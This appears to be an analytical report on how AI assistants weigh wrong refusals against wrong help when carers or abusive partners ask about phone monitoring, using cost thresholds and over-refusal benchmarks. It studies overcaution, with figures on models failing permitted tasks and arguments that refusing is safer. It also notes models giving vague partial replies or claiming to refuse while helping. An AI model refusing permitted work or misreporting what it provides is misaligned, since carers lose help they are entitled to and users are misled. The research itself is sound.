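Survivors of abuse need some of the same answers that abusers want. A woman who suspects that her former husband has her iCloud password might ask what someone could see with it, and so might a man who has just guessed his wife's. All four chatbots that Prakash and colleagues tested tried to answer every question, so their failures with survivors were bad advice rather than refusals. But the test presented every user as a victim, so a survivor who gives no background could get a different response.

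In 21 cases in the same test, the chatbots failed to mention that a partner who knows too much about what a woman does on her phone may have put spyware on it. A refusal would leave that out too, along with everything the chatbots got right. An assistant can usually explain what a kind of monitoring reveals and how to look for it without explaining how to set it up. That explanation helps the woman more than the man, who already knows what he wants to see.

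### Who pays for wrong help

The wife may never learn that her husband used an assistant, so she can't correct his story or appeal. He is satisfied with the help. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to rate chatbot replies while playing someone with either an innocent or a malicious motive. Participants preferred full help in both roles. A developer who relies on users' ratings would therefore count helping the husband as a success.

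Wrong help is often harder to undo than a wrong refusal. A daughter who is wrongly refused can ask again tomorrow, but if a husband has learned where his wife's sister lives, switching off location sharing won't make him forget it. His wife's loss of an account can be just as lasting if he deletes its contents. But some wrong refusals are irreversible too, such as one that leaves a man outdoors on a freezing night.

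Explaining a setting that anyone can find in a phone's menu does less harm than explaining a hidden one, because only the harm that the help adds should count. Refusing to explain it also does less harm, because carers can find the menu too. If half of the refused carers and half of the refused abusers would manage without the assistant, the harm from refusing and the harm from helping both halve, so their ratio stays the same.

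The balance shifts only if one group can manage without help more easily than the other. An abuser who thinks about little else may search for longer than an exhausted carer, which favours helping. But some would-be abusers on the infidelity forums gave up because they lacked the technical ability. An AI agent removes that obstacle by doing the work itself, so the argument that an abuser could have found the method anyway is weaker for an agent than for a chatbot that explains a menu.

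### The threshold for refusing

Let *p* be the probability that a request is abusive, *R* the loss from a wrong refusal and *A* the loss from wrong help. Refusing does harm only if the request is legitimate, so it costs (1 − *p*)*R* on average. Helping does harm only if the request is abusive, so it costs *pA*. Refusing is better when *pA* is larger than (1 − *p*)*R*, which rearranges to:

**refuse when *p* > *R*/(*R* + *A*)**

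In the invented example of requesters who ask for secrecy, *p* was 24 percent, so refusing them is justified only if *A* is more than 0.76 ÷ 0.24, or about 3.2, times *R*. Counting people gives the same ratio. Of the 125 people flagged, 95 were legitimate and 30 abusive, so refusing everyone does 95*R* of harm and helping everyone does 30*A*. If wrong help is twice as bad as a wrong refusal, the assistant should help all of them, including the abusive ones. If it is ten times as bad, the assistant should refuse them and anyone else whose probability of abuse is above 9 percent.

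Both losses depend on the setting. Refusing a door alert could leave the father in danger, so *R* is fairly high. If *A* is only twice as large, the threshold is 33 percent. Refusing to make the daughter his account-recovery contact does much less harm, because she can help him in person, but giving the husband the same power could let him lock his wife out of everything. If *A* is 50 times *R* for that setting, the threshold falls to about 2 percent. An assistant could then reasonably give the same requester the alert but refuse the recovery details.

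The monitored person's situation matters too. *Thwart Me If You Can* found that 1,014 of its stalkerware samples, or 12 percent, could report when a phone entered or left a chosen area. For the father, a locator that sends no alert until he leaves the neighbourhood is one of the least intrusive options. A controlling husband could use the same function to enforce a curfew on his wife.

### Why nobody can measure the losses

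Even if developers could learn the outcomes, the worst ones are rare enough that a large sample might contain none. A carer's lost sleep and a wife's lost friendships also have no common unit. *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability* (2026) points out that the costs someone assigns to errors depend on that person's knowledge, moral values and goals. A developer's goals include avoiding scandal. Newspapers will report that an assistant helped a stalker, but few will report that a carer gave up after a refusal, so a developer may act as if *A* were larger than it is. Users' ratings push the developer to treat *A* as smaller.

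One response is to show how the decision changes under different assumptions about the losses. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate donated kidneys, uses the same kind of threshold to decide whether an organ should follow the usual order of offers. It uses seven cost ratios, chosen in advance, from 0.1 to 9, which move the threshold from 91 percent down to 10 percent. A developer could publish results for monitoring requests in the same way, so that readers who disagree about the losses could see whether their disagreement would change the decision.

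A good threshold doesn't help if the estimate of *p* is bad. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives a medical-screening example with a threshold of one in three. A patient with a true risk of 40 percent should count as positive, but an overconfident model estimates 23 percent and misses the patient. The probabilities for monitoring requests are guesses, so a precise threshold would give a false impression of accuracy. The formula is more useful for identifying what people disagree about when one person wants to refuse and another wants to help.

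### What over-refusal benchmarks measure

Researchers call it over-refusal when a model rejects a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Anyone who understands the phrase can tell that the request is harmless. But a request for an alert when the front door opens could come from a daughter caring for a parent or a husband controlling his wife, and the wording doesn't show which.

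The two best-known collections are XSTest, with 250 handwritten safe prompts, and OR-Bench, with 80,000 generated ones in ten categories, according to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026). OR-Bench (2025) has a privacy category and is large enough that some of its prompts probably concern watching a relative. But neither collection has a category for caregiving or family monitoring, so an assistant's overall score doesn't show how it treats the daughter. Hussain points out that tests for wrong help have a related gap, because safety benchmarks mostly cover openly criminal harm, while surveillance requests often use neutral technical language.

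Newer benchmarks test whether AI agents complete permitted tasks. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, built sets of related tasks that use the same tools but differ in how risky they look and whether the agent has permission. The results from 1,000 of these sets include:

| Model | Completed permitted tasks that looked risky | Avoided forbidden actions in tasks that looked routine |
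|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 were equally safe, but Kimi K3 completed about twice as many of the permitted tasks, so refusing legitimate work isn't always necessary for safety. Some of the unfinished tasks may reflect a lack of skill, although the team tried to keep the difficulty similar. The team selected tasks by type of risk, including 13 kinds of cybercrime, and its main results don't separate carers from anyone else. An agent in these tests can also find out whether it has permission by checking the files and accounts it is working with, which the husband's agent often can't do.

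*BLINDSPOT* (2026), another benchmark for agents, distinguishes over-refusal from refusal justified by a policy or an approval requirement. That distinction would suit family monitoring, where an agent that waits for the wife to accept an invitation before helping her husband hasn't wrongly refused him.

Adding background information can reduce wrong refusals. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests models that take spoken questions, including Qwen3-Omni, which refused 48.8 percent of queries that only seemed harmful. Every model's average refusal rate fell when researchers added a written description of the background. In a monitoring request, though, the background comes from the requester, and a false story about a father with dementia could reduce refusals as much as a true one.

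Telling a model to be stricter is unlikely to help it distinguish the daughter from the husband. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. Every model refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusal than when it stressed answering. The prompts had much smaller and less consistent effects on how well models told safe requests from unsafe ones. For a model of typical ability in this study, the average shift would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74 to 82 percent, and of safe ones from about 4 to 7 percent.

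The choice of model mattered much more for telling the two apart. But the three most advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each answered only 28 to 30 different requests in that part of the study, too few to tell much about how those three compare. Gupta and Tanwisuth also warn that standard tests often score a clarifying question as a refusal. An assistant that asks the daughter what happened last night could therefore get the same score as one that refuses to help her.

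The benchmark in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), which covers requests with two possible meanings, handles clarifying questions better because it counts them as appropriate. It marks a model down for withholding help that the innocent reading deserves, and counts a reply as unsafe if its content would do harm under the harmful reading. Both rules apply to a door alert, because instructions could help the husband and withholding them fails the daughter. A clarifying question passes the test, but the assistant faces the same choice again once the requester answers.

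### When a partial response is better

An assistant has more than two options, and the threshold formula extends to them easily. Suppose *R* is 1 and *A* is 5, so that with only two choices the assistant should refuse above 17 percent. Now add a third choice, a limited and visible version of the monitoring, which costs a legitimate requester 0.2 in lost usefulness and causes harm of 1.5 if the requester is abusive. At a 24 percent probability of abuse, the average costs are:

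- 0.76 for refusing, because 76 percent of these requesters are legitimate.
- 1.20 for full help, which is 24 percent of 5.
- 0.51 for the limited version, which is 76 percent of 0.2 plus 24 percent of 1.5.

With these invented numbers, the limited version is the best choice when the probability of abuse is between about 5 and 35 percent. But if it gives an abuser nearly everything he wanted, so that the harm in a case of abuse is 4.5, its expected harm rises to 1.23 and it becomes the worst of the three. A visible tracker could do this if the husband is happy to control his wife openly.

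| Response | Whom it helps | Whom it burdens | How an abuser could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask one relevant question | A carer who asked for too much or explained too little | Someone in an emergency, or who has already answered it ten times | He invents an answer |
| Offer a less intrusive tool | The monitored person | A carer whose situation really needs more | He takes the small tool and questions her about what it reports |
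| Set up only visible monitoring | Someone who would object if she knew | A carer whose relative finds notices frightening | He monitors her openly and punishes objections |
| Add an end date and review | A child who is growing up, or an adult monitored for one event | A carer whose relative won't recover | He renews it, or pressures her to agree |
| Decline only the concealment | An honest requester who can manage without it | A parent or employer with a rare good reason for secrecy | He accepts the monitoring and hides it by hand |
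| Ask for proof of authority | An adult whose requester has none | Families without papers | He forges a document or misuses a real one |
| Refer to a specialist service | Someone who needs a person's judgement | Anyone who can't wait or has already tried | He poses as a victim to learn what advice she would get |

The closest thing to a trial of such options is a test of TrajSafe, a separate AI model that watches a conversation and advises the assistant. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) gave it five types of response: doing nothing, probing the user's intent, shaping the answer, steering towards a different goal, and refusing. They report that it made simulated conversations less harmful while keeping over-refusal low. However, the malicious users had goals such as developing ransomware, which are much easier to recognise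 as wrong than a door alert. The training also penalised any intervention with an innocent user, so it would have penalised even one sensible question to the daughter.

### Asking, limiting and declining one part

Assistants rarely ask questions unprompted. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could recognise an ambiguous question but usually answered it anyway. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so for at most about 5 percent of ambiguous questions that came without context.

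People seeking help often want to be asked a clarifying question. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in mental-health conversations, users felt invalidated when a chatbot misread their intent, and both users and professionals favoured clarifying questions before a refusal. A carer who is refused help might also feel invalidated.

The assistant should ask a question whose answer changes what it helps set up. "Are you abusing your wife?" is useless. "What do you need to know, and when?" lets a daughter explain that her father goes out at night, which points to a door alert. A husband who tells the same story gets help with the same alert, but the story doesn't justify copying anyone's messages. The question therefore limits what a liar can get, even if it doesn't expose the lie.

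Location sharing for a 13-year-old's journey to school can switch off automatically at the end of term, because the family can easily restart it. A door alert for a father with dementia shouldn't stop automatically, since his daughter might not notice it was off until he was missing. The agent should send her and her brother a reminder, and keep the alert running until someone decides whether to continue it.

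When an assistant helps with monitoring but declines to conceal it, it should tell the requester which part it won't do. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, partial help reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. But the "partial" replies were deliberately vague and didn't admit to leaving anything out. A daughter who gets vague instructions for a door sensor could believe it works when it doesn't.

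Hussain warns about the opposite fault, in which a model says it is refusing but provides the help anyway. If an assistant tells the husband that it won't hide a tracker, it shouldn't then describe the settings that would hide it. He could also accept help with visible tracking and look up how to hide it himself. Refusing to help with concealment is therefore enough when a parent with authority is monitoring a young child, but when the person monitored is a capable adult, she should also have to agree to it.

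### Asking for proof of authority

It makes sense to ask for proof of powers that only a document can give, such as control of an elderly father's bank accounts. Demanding proof for every request would exclude most family carers. A parent may also struggle to prove authority over a child, because a birth certificate doesn't show whether a court has later restricted contact.

If the daughter uploaded a power of attorney or a capacity assessment, she would be giving her father's private information to an AI company he may never have heard of. Asking for these papers also wouldn't deter a forger, who loses nothing by uploading a fake.

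The assistant would often do better to leave the check to an institution that already has to make it. If the daughter needs to manage her father's savings, the assistant can explain how to register her power of attorney with his bank. The bank can then compare the document with its records and give her a separate login, so she doesn't have to use her father's. This takes longer than changing his recovery number, which is an advantage if she has no authority.

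*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* found that claims of legal authority made small models refuse more often, and it cites a study of cybersecurity requests in which explicit authorisation had the same effect. Larger models may behave differently. Before asking carers for documents, a developer should check that an honest mention of a court order doesn't make the assistant less helpful.

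### Referring someone to a service

A dementia nurse can ask about sleep, medicines and pain, and may find a reason for the father's night-time walks that no sensor would reveal. A dementia service in Britain can also tell the daughter about the Herbert Protocol, a form on which families record a person's description, habits and usual places so that police can start searching sooner. The form helps with the same danger as a tracker without collecting his location. But if he went out last night, she needs the door alert before the appointment, and giving her a referral instead of practical help would amount to refusing her.

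Specialist help with technology abuse is scarce. Prakash and colleagues knew of only three clinics for it in the United States. Helplines reach more people, and their advocates can help a woman plan for her partner's reaction. A clinic that Levin (2026) describes in a University of Maryland article advises survivors on removing an abuser from their accounts before they end the relationship. Some of its callers fear that their abusers will stalk them with apps meant for monitoring children.

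Sending a survivor to a specialist chatbot is less reassuring. Levin reports on a study of 36 chatbots for domestic-violence survivors, developed in 22 countries. Only a handful had a privacy policy, some saved conversations without clearly telling users, and some failed to ask follow-up questions. A saved conversation is dangerous if an abuser reads his partner's phone. The researcher, Julio Poveda, suggests a button that quickly replaces the page with something harmless, but this wouldn't remove the conversation from the survivor's account history.

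An assistant can refer the husband too, for example to Respect, a British charity that runs a helpline for people worried about their own abusive behaviour. He is more likely to call if the assistant describes the helpline as help for people who can't stop checking on their partners than if the referral sounds like a judgment of him.

### Why warnings and accusations can raise the danger

If an assistant suspects abuse, warning the wife could endanger her, because her husband may read the message first or notice her reaction. Phone makers face the same problem with stalkerware warnings. Chatbots often overlook this danger. In the test by Prakash and colleagues, they failed in 88 cases to tell survivors not to tip off the abuser, and in 80 cases to mention that a change could make the abuse worse. Survivors in the same study raised the fear of escalation 72 times.

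Those findings concern survivors who change their own phones and accounts, and nobody seems to have tested what happens when an assistant warns a monitored person. The risk is still serious enough that an assistant shouldn't send an unsolicited warning based on a guess. An ordinary sharing invitation is safer because it doesn't mention suspicion, but it can still pressure a frightened woman if her husband is waiting for her to accept.

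Accusing the husband can also hurt his wife. He may assume she has complained about him, or demand to know what she has been telling people. If the probability of abuse is only 24 percent, most people accused this way will be innocent.

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) grades refusals from one to five. A level-two refusal offers a useful, safe alternative, while a level-five refusal moralises, rejects even safe related requests or ends the conversation. If a man asks an assistant to hide a tracker from a woman, it can stay at level two by saying, "I can't hide this from her, but I can help you send her an invitation." It can say this without judging whether he is abusive. If he says he is going to hurt her, the assistant no longer has to guess whether she is in danger. It should stop helping with the monitoring and urge him to get away from her and call for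 help.

### What each requester should get

| Requester | Help with now | Ask or check first | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother of a 13-year-old | Visible location sharing for the school journey, ending with the term | What has happened, before any access to messages | A hidden app that reads everything |
| Daughter of a man with dementia | A night-time door alert and a locator for when he leaves the neighbourhood | How he responds to the locator, and who else can review it | Copies of all his messages, and taking over his accounts without authority |
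| Employer | Visible tracking of work phones during shifts | Whether drivers know, and who approves a search for one driver's history | Tracking off duty, or looking for union organisers |
| Husband | An invitation that his wife can accept or ignore | Whether she wants it, preferably by letting her set it up | Hiding it, reading her messages or controlling her recovery details |

The exceptions described earlier still apply, such as when a wife wants her husband alerted to her seizures or when a stranger is threatening a child. An employer who needs secrecy to investigate a theft should take that request to a lawyer, since an assistant can't check the evidence.

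A husband who claims to have a father with dementia will get the same help as the daughter, but without the settings that would do the most damage.

### A stricter or a more trusting default

The argument for a stricter default is that wrong help can harm a monitored person who isn't in the conversation and can't object, whereas a requester who is wrongly refused can explain more or go elsewhere. An abuser can also keep trying until one conversation succeeds. Because a company applies its default to a huge number of requests, even a small share of wrong help could affect many people, and measuring users' satisfaction won't reveal the harm. Honest requesters can usually manage without secrecy or full access.

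Supporters of a more trusting default reply that most people asking about a door alarm or a child's phone are probably telling the truth, and that a strict assistant refuses them help in order to stop abusers who can reword the request. If only 5 percent of requests are abusive and there is no other warning sign, refusing is justified only when wrong help is at least 19 times as harmful as a wrong refusal. Strictness most harms the carers with the least time, money and technical skill. The experiment on system prompts also suggests that a stricter instruction would mostly increase refusals and do little to improve judgement.

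Trusting the person asking makes more sense when they want limited, visible monitoring of a child or of someone who may be unable to manage safely alone, because refusing can leave that person in danger and helping gives an abuser relatively little. Strictness makes more sense when the request is to hide monitoring from a capable adult, copy all their messages or take over their accounts. Wrongly helping does more harm in those cases, and refusing does less because honest people seldom need those things.

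Location sharing between partners is the hardest case, because whether it is harmful depends on conversations that the assistant never hears. If a husband asks how to see his wife's location, the assistant can explain a method that requires her to accept an invitation. This takes a contented couple a few seconds and prevents a husband who doesn't have her phone from setting up the sharing secretly. It does little for a wife who is afraid to say no, but refusing to help any couple wouldn't protect her much either, because her husband can make her turn on the sharing herself.
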